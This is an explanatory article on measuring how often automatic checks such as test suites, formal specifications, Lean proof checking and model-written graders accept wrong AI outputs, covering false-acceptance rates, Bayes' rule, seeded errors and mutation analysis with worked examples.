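# Measuring How Often Automatic Checks Accept Wrong Outputs

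## What a false acceptance is and which rates describe it

A computer can check some AI outputs without a person reading them. For example, a language model may write a function, and a set of tests runs it on sample inputs. The model may also write a program with a formal description of what the program must do, and a verification tool tries to prove that the two match. Or it may write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and Lean checks whether each step follows. A check is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output, and a checkable format is a form of output on which one can run a check. Developers score models by the pass rate, the share of outputs that the check accepts. They also use checks to pick one of many attempts and to choose training data.

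A false acceptance happens when a check accepts a wrong output, and it can happen in all three formats. One exercise in HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports a solution that wrongly turned decimal numbers into integers. The original tests contained only integers, so the solution passed. A sorting routine's specification might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it. In Lean, someone who wants to prove that for every number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$ might write "there is an $n$" instead of "for every $n$". The theorem is then trivial (take $n = 1$ and the prime 2), and Lean accepts the proof.

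None of these checks malfunctioned. Acceptance shows that the output met the condition somebody wrote, but that condition can leave out part of what they wanted.

### What tests, specifications and proof checkers establish

A test suite is a collection of inputs, each with a rule for deciding whether the program's result on that input is right. The suite accepts a program that satisfies every rule, so acceptance is evidence about those inputs only. Researchers who study automatic bug fixing call a patch "plausible" if it passes a specified suite, and correct if it does what the requirement asks across its whole domain (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*). The expected results come from sources such as an older version of the code, a reference solution or a person's reading of the task, and running more tests does not show that they are right. A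 test can also execute a faulty line without checking the value it produces. The software that processes test results can introduce errors too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed 35 tasks from one benchmark because the program that read its test logs counted skipped tests as passes.

A specification states what a program must do as conditions on its inputs and outputs. A program verifier tries to prove that every permitted input leads to an output that meets the conditions. Such a proof is much stronger than a passed test suite because it covers all permitted inputs, but it shows that the program is correct only if the conditions are. When a language model writes the conditions too, they can differ widely from what was intended. *VerusEval* (2026) compared model-written specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, with reference specifications. Among the accepted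 specifications that had an equivalence score, 46.8% were proved equivalent to the reference. On that evidence alone, the other 53.2% would be unresolved cases, meaning outputs that an audit cannot settle as right or wrong, because a missing proof of equivalence does not show a difference. But *VerusEval* also screened the accepted specifications with three semantic checks, and even on a generous count only 46.5% passed.

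The kernel of a proof checker such as Lean (the core program that does the checking) accepts a proof object only if it proves the given formal proposition. Stroebl and colleagues therefore class proof checkers as free of false positives, which seems fair as far as the formal statement goes. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithSieve* that Lean verifies only the statement submitted to it. A translation from ordinary mathematical language can drop an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion, and the result may still be provable. So the same Lean check can have a false-acceptance rate of practically zero if "wrong" means "does not prove this formal statement", but a substantial one if it means "does not prove the theorem that the user had in mind".

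### Four counts and three rates

Counting false acceptances requires a reference judgment, a verdict that auditors treat as the truth. It can come from experts, a stronger check or a proof. Each output is correct or wrong according to the reference judgment, and accepted or rejected by the check, which gives four counts.

FaithSieve supplies a real example. The system looks for the first error in a proof written in ordinary language, partly by translating pieces of the proof into Lean. Before it relies on a Lean result, a filter built on a language model decides whether the Lean statement still says what the original claim said. Two experts independently reviewed 135 such statements and resolved their disagreements, with these results:

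| Experts' judgment | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (correct) | 105 | 10 | 115 |
| Unfaithful (wrong) | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 118 | 17 | 135 |

Three rates come out of the table, each with its own denominator:

- The **false-acceptance rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts: 13 of 20, or 65%.
- The **false-rejection rate** is the share of correct outputs that the check rejects: 10 of 115, or 8.7%.
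- The **wrong share among accepted outputs** is 13 of 118, or 11%.

The 11% and the 65% describe the same filter. The 11% is the relevant rate when deciding whether to trust a statement the filter has accepted. The filter also accepts most of the bad statements it receives, at a rate of 65%.

The 11% is low mainly because the translation step produced few unfaithful statements. Of the 135 statements, 115 were already faithful, so a filter that accepted everything would have had a wrong share of about 15% (20 in 135). Wang and colleagues report the filter's result as 88.98% precision, which sounds more impressive than a reduction from 15% to 11%. In the full system, the filter also sends rejected statements back for revision with a report of what drifted. When Wang and colleagues loosened or disabled it, the system's accuracy at locating the first error in olympiad proofs fell from 81.43%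 to 70.86%. Twenty unfaithful statements are also too few to estimate the 65% precisely.

A low false-acceptance rate means little without the false-rejection rate, since a check that rejects everything never accepts a wrong output. This is a practical problem when language models write the checks. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write checks for tasks that AI agents carry out. On tasks where the check inspects an agent's actions or their effects on its environment, checks written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 0.0% of the deliberate attacks but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. In one banking task, a check written by GPT-6-astra rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of allowed tools left out a harmless look-up that the task permitted.

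### How the wrong share depends on the generator

The false-acceptance rate and the wrong share are linked by the quality of whatever produces the outputs. Write $p$ for the share of outputs that are correct, $t$ for the share of correct outputs that the check accepts (one minus the false-rejection rate) and $f$ for the false-acceptance rate. Of all outputs, a fraction $tp$ are correct and accepted, and a fraction $f(1-p)$ are wrong and accepted. Nothing else gets accepted, so

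$$\text{wrong share among accepted outputs} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + tp}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. Suppose a check has a false-acceptance rate of 20% and accepts 95% of correct outputs, and three generators of different quality each submit 1,000 outputs:

| Generator is right | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Pass rate | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 760 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
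| 50% of the time | 475 | 100 | 57.5% | 17% |
| 20% of the time | 190 | 160 | 35% | 46% |

Every row uses the same check. In the top row, it accepts 40 wrong outputs and rejects 40 correct ones, so the errors happen to cancel and the pass rate equals the true share of correct outputs. In the bottom row, the pass rate is 35% although only 20% of the generator's outputs are correct. A raw pass rate therefore needs correcting before anyone reads it as accuracy.

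The same thing happens within a single benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, performs on HumanEval, using values from their data. In it, Llama is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests accept all correct solutions and a quarter of wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives that about 4% of accepted solutions are wrong on easy tasks and about 63% on hard ones.

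Sampling until something passes does not get around this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws $N$ independent candidates for a task and submits one at random from those that the check accepts. With $s = tp + f(1-p)$ for the chance that a single candidate passes, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches $tp/s$, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. This ceiling equals one minus the wrong share. More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't change the wrong share on that task.

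The worked table holds $f$ fixed while the generator changes, but with real generators $f$ changes too. Iyengar compared 17 models, using HumanEval's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, as the reference judgment. The false-acceptance rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose with the models' accuracy almost without exception (a rank correlation of 0.97). A plausible explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on nearly any input, while a strong model's wrong programs fail only on inputs that the original tests do not cover. Whatever the reason, a false-acceptance rate describes a check paired with a source of outputs, and Iyengar advises measuring it again whenever the generator changes.

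Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, whose released samples the comparison reuses. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that *weaker* models have more false positives. The results are opposite because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that passed. Both results can be true. As a hypothetical example, if the strong model is right 90% of the time with $f$ at 31%, the weak model is right 10% of the time with $f$ at 1.5%, and the tests accept every correct program, then about 3% of the strong model's passing solutions are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's, even though the tests catch nearly all of the weak model's errors.

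### Counting outputs, tasks or accepted outputs

Audits often collect many outputs for each task, so they can count either outputs or tasks. Suppose an audit collects ten outputs for each of 100 tasks. Of the 1,000 outputs, 600 are wrong, and the check accepts 30 of the wrong ones and 380 of the correct ones. The false-acceptance rate is 30 in 600, or 5%. The wrong share among accepted outputs is 30 in 410, or about 7%. The audit can also report the share of tasks with a known wrong pass, meaning tasks for which it found at least one accepted wrong output. That share is 30% if the 30 false acceptances fall on 30 different tasks, but only 3% if they all fall on three badly tested tasks.

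In practice, false acceptances cluster on particular problems. On the public tests of CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found a false-acceptance rate of zero for most problems and high rates for a few. Stroebl and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong on 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, and that those tasks accounted for much of the overall effect.

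The share of tasks with a known wrong pass also grows with the number of outputs audited per task. If each output has a 1% chance of being both wrong and accepted, an audit of one output per task will flag about 1% of tasks, and an audit of 100 outputs per task will flag about 63%. The share is hard to interpret without the number of outputs per task.

Yin and colleagues compute their rates within each task and then average over tasks, so a task with two wrong outputs counts as much as a task with a hundred. If a check accepts 1 of 2 wrong outputs on one task and 10 of 100 on another, the average over tasks is 30%, while pooling all the outputs gives 11%. Averaging is better for describing a typical task, and pooling is better for describing how often a typical wrong output is accepted.

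Many audits examine only the outputs that the check accepted. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 bug-fixing tasks in which generated tests served as the check. Of the 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed these tests, 50 (21.8%) failed a held-out evaluation. After rounds of revision using the same tests, 251 patches passed, of which 64 (25.5%) failed the held-out evaluation. Revision therefore produced a net increase of 22 accepted patches and 14 wrong acceptances. The false-acceptance rate can't be calculated from these counts, because they leave out the wrong patches that the generated tests rejected.

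The phrase "false positive rate" covers several of these quantities, sometimes within one paper:

| Where | What the authors count as false positives | Out of | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar | wrong outputs accepted | wrong outputs | false-acceptance rate |
| Stroebl and colleagues | wrong outputs accepted | accepted outputs | wrong share among accepted outputs |
| Yin and colleagues | attacks accepted | attacks, averaged over tasks | false-acceptance rate, attacks only |
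| Wang and colleagues, on the filter | unfaithful statements accepted | unfaithful statements | false-acceptance rate |
| Wang and colleagues, on the whole system | correct proofs flagged as wrong | correct proofs | false-rejection rate |

The last two rows come from the same appendix material, where the "FPR" is 65% for the filter and 9.15% for the full system on olympiad proofs. "Positive" means "faithful" in the first figure and "erroneous" in the second.

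*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, reports that adding tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the dataset's false positive rate from 62% to 4%. It also reports that drawing fewer samples per problem tends to lower such rates. The share of wrong solutions that pass has no reason to depend on the number of samples, so the 62% and 4% are probably closer to the share of passing solutions that are wrong.

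### Checks whose error has a proven bound

In an interactive proof, a concept from theoretical computer science, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier to try to convince it that a claim is true. Nobody has to measure the verifier's false-acceptance rate, because a mathematical proof bounds it. The exchange must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false claim accepted except with some small probability, called the soundness error. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, distinguish statistical soundness, which holds even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in feasible (polynomial) time.

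Freivalds' check of a matrix product shows how a randomised check can bound its false acceptance rate. Someone claims that multiplying two large matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and checks whether $A(Br)$ equals $Cr$, which takes far less computation than multiplying $A$ and $B$ again. The check always accepts a correct $C$, and it accepts a wrong one with probability at most one half. Repeating it with $k$ fresh random vectors lowers this bound to $2^{-k}$, so ten repetitions bring it below 0.1%.

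This bound holds for every wrong $C$, including one that an adversary chose to be hard to catch. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) contrasts this guarantee with an error rate averaged over a collection of tasks, which can be low even when some wrong claims are accepted every time. All the rates in the earlier tables are averages of this weaker kind.

A proven bound may be loose. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser tests a conference schedule by checking one of its $J$ requirements at random, which exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least $1/J$. With 50 requirements, a single check could miss a schedule's only conflict 98% of the time. Repeating a check raises the chance of rejecting a true claim if the verifier is a person who makes mistakes or the prover sometimes answers a fair question badly. If a true claim has a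 98% chance of passing each round, it passes ten independent rounds only 82% of the time.

Test suites offer no such guarantee. Rerunning deterministic tests on the same program returns the same verdict. Fresh random inputs help in practice but give no bound, because nobody knows in advance what fraction of inputs a wrong program fails on, and it might be one in a billion. Classical interactive proofs also assume a computation with an exact mathematical definition. Chen and colleagues note that the results do not carry over directly when correctness depends on human judgment or on an outside database such as the web. They recover guarantees in restricted cases, such as when a few wrong answers from the human or the database would not change the result.

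Some papers borrow terms and methods from formal proof systems without their guarantees. Stroebl and colleagues use "soundness" for the measured share of wrong solutions that the tests reject, which is 0.75 in the Llama example. This is a frequency on one benchmark, not a guarantee about any particular program. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one language model question another in the style of an interactive proof, but explicitly gives up the formal guarantee and tests whether accepted answers are more accurate than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the difference in accuracy collapsed.

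Repetition is also unreliable when the check is a language model acting as a judge, because judges share mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter, and labelled answers were needed to find out whether voting would raise or lower it.

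## Testing a check on outputs already known to be wrong

To measure a false-acceptance rate directly, auditors can collect outputs that they already know are wrong, run the check on them and count how many it accepts. The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each task, collect wrong outputs, with labels from a reference judgment that does not depend on the check.
2. Collect correct outputs for the same tasks, with labels from the same reference.
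3. Run the check on both groups with the settings it has in normal use, including time limits.
4. Fill in the four counts, separately for each source of wrong outputs.

The labels have to be independent of the check being tested. If "wrong" just means that this check rejects the output, the false-acceptance rate is zero by construction. Auditors also need to separate rejections from breakdowns, since a test suite that crashes on every program would otherwise count as rejecting all the wrong ones. In *QTestBench*, Terki, Innan and colleagues (2026) audited tests that language models had written for quantum programs. They first ran each suite on a trusted solution and recorded separately whether the suite ran at all. They left out any solution that their reference could not label.

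Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because the same check can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on where the wrong outputs come from. The sources below are listed roughly by how hard their outputs are to reject, starting with the easiest.

### Empty and constant outputs

A program that does nothing, or returns the same answer every time, is the easiest wrong output to produce, and nobody will dispute that it is wrong. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used such dummy programs to audit 200 tasks in which a model must rebuild an existing program, such as the database SQLite, from its executable file and documentation. An AI agent wrote most of the tests. On average, 18.5% of a task's tests accepted a dummy program. One weak test ran the program with its help option and checked only that it exited without an error, and another checked for an asterisk somewhere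 in the output.

Yang and colleagues then added a linter (a tool that flags suspicious patterns in code) and told the agent which of its tests passed the dummy or failed the original program. The agent revised those tests, and the average fell to 3.7%. The researchers deleted any test that still passed the dummy. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same.

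The 18.5% is the share of individual tests that accept the dummy, not the false-acceptance rate of a whole suite. If 142 of a typical task's 770 tests accept the dummy, the other 628 still reject it, so a suite that requires a pass on every test correctly rejects it. The weak tests do raise ProgramBench's secondary score, the share of tests passed, since a program that does nothing would score 18.5%. Most of the information in the published results comes from that score, because none of the nine models passed every test on any task.

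Dummy outputs expose only the worst checks. A test suite that rejects an empty program might still accept one that handles the main case and gets everything else wrong.

### Injected defects

Auditors can also take a correct program and break it on purpose. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for RAL-Bench, a benchmark of 38 tasks in which a model builds a whole application from a short description. They injected two defects per task, 76 in all. The functional test suites, which have about 11 tests each, caught all 76. Separate robustness tests, which use invalid and extreme inputs, caught 37.5%.

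Pan and colleagues call this a sanity check, and it is not much more than that. Interpreting the score requires knowing how hard the defects were to catch. Almost any test that calls a central function will catch a defect that breaks it. A perfect score on 76 such defects would show that the tests run the main features and check the results, but it would be little evidence that they catch mistakes that appear only on unusual inputs.

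Injected defects also differ in kind from many real errors. Each is a local fault in an otherwise correct program, whereas a model may produce clean code that solves the wrong problem. Mutation analysis makes the choice of defects less arbitrary by generating many of them by rule, but it still starts from a correct program.

### Archived wrong submissions

Programming contests produce large archives of real attempts, each with a verdict from the official tests. In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used such an archive to audit test suites generated by language models. On 80 problems with about 200 labelled solutions each, suites of 50 tests accepted 94.5% of the correct solutions and rejected 86.0% of the wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 14%.

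How far to trust a figure like this depends on the mix of errors in the archive. Many contestants make the same simple mistakes, so a suite can reject most of an archive without ever testing for the rare ones. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built a benchmark called TC-Bench to correct for this. For each problem they recorded which official tests each wrong program fails, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

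| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Program C fails the same tests as B, so it adds nothing. The rank of this table is 3, meaning that at most three rows can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. For each problem, Luo and colleagues keep as many wrong programs as the rank, choosing ones that share as few failed tests as possible. The rank also limits how many official tests are needed. In the example, tests 1, 2 and 4 reject all four programs, and test 3 is redundant because its column is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2.

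Before the selection, they removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, since almost any suite would reject those. They started with 2.2 million submissions and ended up with 9,347 wrong programs on 877 problems.

On a sample of 100 problems, tests generated by one method rejected nearly 100% of the full pool of wrong programs but only a little over half of the selected ones. Drawing 20 wrong programs per problem at random did not help, because a random sample contains the same common mistakes as the full pool. On TC-Bench as a whole, the best combination of model and method rejected just under 63% of the wrong programs, so its false-acceptance rate was about 37%.

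The method's false-acceptance rate depends on which pool is used, so neither figure is definitive. The full pool weights each mistake by how often contestants made it, while the selected pool gives rare mistakes about as much weight as common ones. The selected pool is better for comparing test generators, but it exaggerates how often a typical wrong submission would get through. The failure pattern is also an imperfect proxy for the underlying mistake, because different bugs can cause exactly the same tests to fail.

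Another problem with all archives labelled by official tests is that they record as correct any wrong program those tests accepted. Such an archive can show how a new test suite compares with the official one, but it can't reveal errors that the official one misses.

The AlphaCode team's 2022 audit of CodeContests, the source of the drop from 62% to 4%, looked for those errors. The team read one passing solution for each of 50 problems, so the 4% is two wrong solutions. Later work gives some reasons for caution about the 4%. Iyengar found that false acceptances on this dataset cluster on a few problems, and reading one solution per problem is unlikely to reveal such a cluster. The TC-Bench result also shows that a test suite can do very well on common errors and poorly on rare ones. And because the team read only accepted solutions, the two percentages leave out any correct programs that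 the extra tests had started to reject.

### Wrong attempts by models at the same task

The best pool for measuring how often a check accepts a model's mistakes is that model's own wrong attempts. A pool from another source could be misleading, because Iyengar's false-acceptance rates differed widely between models.

Terki and colleagues built a pool of this kind. They had five models write tests for eight challenges in PennyLane and ten tasks in Qiskit, two toolkits for quantum programming. The same models separately wrote solutions, which the benchmarks' official checkers labelled. For Qiskit this gave 119 correct and 80 wrong solutions. The scores below are averages over the five models that wrote the tests:

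| Task set | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PennyLane | 70% | 69% |
| Qiskit | 60% | 74% |

In Terki and colleagues' results, model-written tests were better at rejecting incorrect code than at accepting correct code on Qiskit, and the two rates were about equal on PennyLane. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that models write tests that are better at accepting correct code.

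The conclusion may come partly from an averaging error. Three of the ten Qiskit tasks had no wrong solutions, so their rejection rate is undefined, and the paper's table leaves them out. The table gives rejection rates of 0.65 to 0.85 for the five models, but the text gives 0.45 to 0.60. The lower figures are almost exactly seven tenths of the higher ones, as they would be if the text's averages counted the three undefined tasks as zeros.

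A general weakness of this source is that some tasks have no wrong attempts. These tend to be the easy tasks, and they will become more common as models improve. Repeated sampling or weaker models can produce wrong attempts for them, but weaker models make errors that are easier to catch.

Using wrong outputs that the check has already screened can also give a misleading false-acceptance rate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on real software projects and graded every request with hidden tests. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the requests, so their failures provide many realistic examples of wrong code. But an agent normally submits its work once its own tests pass. Its wrong submissions are therefore mostly programs that those tests had already accepted, and running the tests on them again would give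 a false-acceptance rate near 100%. A fair audit of an agent's tests needs wrong programs that those tests didn't help select, such as other agents' failed attempts at the same request.

Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a wrong submission. Those mistakes mattered because a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from clean code.

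Even a good pool of model attempts contains only the mistakes that models happened to make. A check that rejects every wrong output in the pool can still accept one built specifically to defeat it.

### Why the pool needs correct outputs too

Two test suites from QTestBench show how an audit can mislead when it uses only correct outputs or only wrong ones. On one challenge, a suite written by DeepSeek V3.2 rejected every wrong solution but also rejected the trusted human solution. On another, a suite written by GPT-5.4 accepted every solution, correct or wrong, because it inspected the structure of the code and never ran the code on the official inputs.

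Test suites that reject correct programs seem to be common. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write test suites from short descriptions of Python tasks, and used a much stronger set of tests as the reference. The models' suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The models had invented requirements and often worked out the expected results wrongly. Yet the same models did well at judging single programs as correct or incorrect, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.74 and 0.90.

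Chen and colleagues then discarded any suite that rejected a program known to be correct. This filter reduced false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but it kept only 5% to 39% of the suites. It also can't detect vacuous suites, which accept everything. These made up 43% of the remaining suites for the weakest model, so suites that pass the filter still need to be tested on known-wrong programs.

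Repairing the suites worked better. Chen and colleagues kept the inputs that a model had chosen and replaced its wrong expected results with those returned by a reference solution. Between 3.3 and 10.6 times as many suites then survived, and they still caught at least 94% of wrong programs. The models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the answers, and nobody could have discovered this just by checking whether the suites rejected wrong programs.

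UniCode has a similar example. Zheng and colleagues take the expected results from a majority vote among model-written solutions. They tried removing solutions that disagreed with a slow but simple program on small inputs before the vote, and sending unresolved votes to a language model. With these changes, acceptance of correct programs rose from 86.7% to 94.5%, but rejection of wrong programs rose only from 85.2% to 86.0%. A test on wrong programs alone would have shown almost no improvement.

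The two error rates also pull against each other. A program has to pass every test in a suite, so an extra test can only lower the number of programs accepted, whether they are correct or wrong. Zheng and colleagues tried suites of several sizes on 960 human-written solutions to 48 problems:

| Tests per suite | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.0% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 18.6% | 4.2% |
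| 50 | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| 80 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 120 | 10.0% | 8.3% |

They settled on 50 tests. Someone choosing training data might prefer 120, because including a wrong program may do more harm than leaving out a correct one.

One correct program per task may not show how often a test suite rejects correct programs, because the suite may have been fitted to that program's quirks. When Chen and colleagues ran the surviving suites on correct programs from other model families, the false-rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. Luo and colleagues use eight correct programs per problem to screen out invalid tests. They choose from the faster solutions because slow ones time out on demanding tests, which would lead auditors to discard good tests.

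### Planting wrong outputs among accepted ones

Outputs that pass the first check often go to a second check or a human reviewer. To test this second stage, auditors can take wrong outputs that they know pass the first check, mix them unmarked into the accepted outputs, and count how many the second stage catches. Dummies and obvious defects are less useful here because the first check usually removes them. The planted outputs should resemble the rest in length and style so that those features don't give them away. Auditors also need to record which outputs they planted, or the errors may end up in a product or in training data.

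Planting can also give an estimate of how many errors nobody has found. The method, called error seeding, is associated with Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM. Suppose auditors plant 20 wrong outputs. Reviewers find 15 of them, along with 30 wrong outputs that nobody planted. They caught 75% of the planted errors, so if they also caught 75% of the others, those 30 are three quarters of the total. The total is then about 40, and about 10 remain. In general, with $S$ planted errors of which reviewers find $s$, and $n$ unplanted errors found, the estimated number of unplanted errors is

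$$\hat{N} = \frac{nS}{s}.$$

Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has marks.

With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. Finding 15 of them is consistent with a true catch rate of about 51% to 91%, so the total could be between 33 and 59, and the number remaining between 3 and 29.

The 30 must also be real errors, so someone has to confirm each flag before counting it. Cuadron and Gupta asked coding agents to accept or reject finished code, and the agents were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Given 20 planted errors and 100 correct outputs, a reviewer who flags half of everything would flag 10 of the planted errors and 50 of the correct outputs. If the auditors took every flag at face value, the formula would give 100 errors among the correct outputs, which have none.

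The estimate also assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If reviewers catch a share $q_p$ of planted errors and a share $q_n$ of natural ones, and there are really $N$ natural errors, the estimate will come out near

$$N \times \frac{q_n}{q_p}.$$

The estimate of remaining errors will be too low if the planted errors are too easy to find, and too high if they are too hard. If reviewers find every planted error, the formula gives an estimate of zero, even if many subtle errors remain. A perfect score like the one on RAL-Bench's 76 defects would give that estimate.

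In QTestBench, Terki and colleagues tested the assumption that suites reject natural errors and mutants at the same rate. They ran the same suites on models' natural errors and on mutants, which they made by introducing small faults into the reference solution. On PennyLane, the suites rejected 69% of each, so the assumption held well. On the seven Qiskit tasks that had natural errors, they rejected 74% of the natural errors but only 47% of the mutants. On two of those tasks, they rejected most of the natural errors and none of the mutants. At the overall Qiskit rates, the suites would reject about 30 of 40 natural errors, and dividing that by the 47% mutant rate would give an estimate of about 63 errors.

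The bias can also be in the opposite direction, and larger. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, which list the answers a grader should accept. They added a wrong answer to some keys and removed a right answer from others. Models reviewing the keys detected the extra answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones, presumably because a reviewer can see an extra answer but has to think of a missing one. In one comparison, the detection rate for missing answers was only 9 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate on keys without errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

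Missing answers were also the more common natural error. In a production system with 43,227 scored items, they outnumbered extra answers by about ten to one, according to a model acting as judge. Suppose 40 natural errors had that mix, all the planted errors were extra answers, and reviewers caught extra answers six times as often as missing ones. The estimated number of natural errors would then be about 10, a quarter of the true number.

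Auditors can reduce this bias by planting real errors instead of invented ones. These are outputs from the generator that the first check accepted but a stronger reference later rejected. Auditors can also make a separate estimate for each kind of error, as long as they plant enough of each. Neither step helps with errors that the stronger reference also misses, because auditors have no examples of those to plant.

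## Mutation analysis of test suites

Mutation analysis uses fixed rules to make many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on each copy. The copies are called mutants, and the share of them that the suite rejects is the suite's mutation score. Software testers say that a test "kills" a mutant it rejects.

### The procedure on a small function

1. Take a correct program and confirm that the suite accepts it. A suite that fails the original would reject mutants for reasons unrelated to the changes.
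2. Apply mutation operators, which are rules for making one small change, wherever they fit. Typical operators replace a constant, swap one comparison for another, alter a branch condition or delete a statement.
3. Discard mutants that do not compile and mutants that duplicate one another.
4. Run the suite on each remaining mutant and count the rejections.
5. Inspect the survivors. Each one either behaves exactly as the original does, which makes it an equivalent mutant, or points to a missing test.

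Take a Python function that decides whether a year is a leap year, where `%` gives the remainder after division:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose the suite has three tests. It expects "true" for 2024 and "false" for 2023 and 1900.

| Mutant | Change | 2024 | 2023 | 1900 | Suite's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `year % 4 == 0` becomes `year % 4 != 0` | false | true | false | rejects |
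| B | `and` becomes `or` | true | true | true | rejects |
| C | `year % 400 == 0` becomes `year % 400 != 0` | true | false | true | rejects |
| D | delete `or year % 400 == 0` | true | false | false | accepts |
| E | `year % 100 != 0` becomes `year % 100 > 0` | true | false | false | accepts |

The suite rejects three of the five mutants, a raw score of 60%. Mutant D gets the year 2000 wrong, and it survives because no test tries a year divisible by 400. Adding a test for 2000 would reject it. No test could reject mutant E, because in Python the remainder after dividing by 100 is never negative, so "not zero" and "greater than zero" mean the same thing. With E removed, the score is three out of four, or 75%, and adding the test for 2000 raises it to 100%.

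### From a mutation score to a false-acceptance rate

Write $C$ for the number of distinct mutants that compile, $E$ for the number of equivalent ones and $K$ for the number that the suite rejects. Only $C-E$ of the mutants are wrong programs, so the suite's false-acceptance rate on them is

$$f = \frac{C-E-K}{C-E} = 1 - \frac{K}{C-E}.$$

Once equivalent mutants are removed, one minus the mutation score is therefore a false-acceptance rate, but only for errors like the mutants. The improved leap-year suite has a perfect score, yet it accepts a function that returns `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`. That function returns the correct result for all four tested years but not for 2100. The operators above could not produce it with a single change.

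Removing the equivalent mutants is difficult because no algorithm can identify all of them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, leave them in the count, arguing that they are usually negligible. But *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants are equivalent. Suppose a suite rejects 60 of 100 mutants. If 4 of the 100 are equivalent, the suite accepts 36 of the 96 wrong programs, or 37.5%, but if 39 are equivalent, it accepts 1 of 61, or under 2%. When auditors can't tell whether some surviving mutants are equivalent, they can report a range, counting those mutants first as equivalent and then as wrong.

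### Why executing a line is not enough

Many developers judge a suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The leap-year function has a single line of logic, so one test on 2024 gives 100% line coverage. That test would reject only mutant A of the four wrong mutants. If the test called the function without checking the answer, coverage would stay at 100% and the mutation score would fall to zero.

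To detect a fault, a test has to execute the faulty code on an input where the fault changes something, and the change has to reach a value that the test checks. Line coverage shows only that the code ran, and more demanding forms of coverage don't guarantee the other conditions either. For example, a program that doubles a number instead of squaring it can follow the correct path and still return the right answer for 2. For similar reasons, Rapps and Weyuker (1985) argued in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information* that choosing tests by a program's control flow alone is inadequate.

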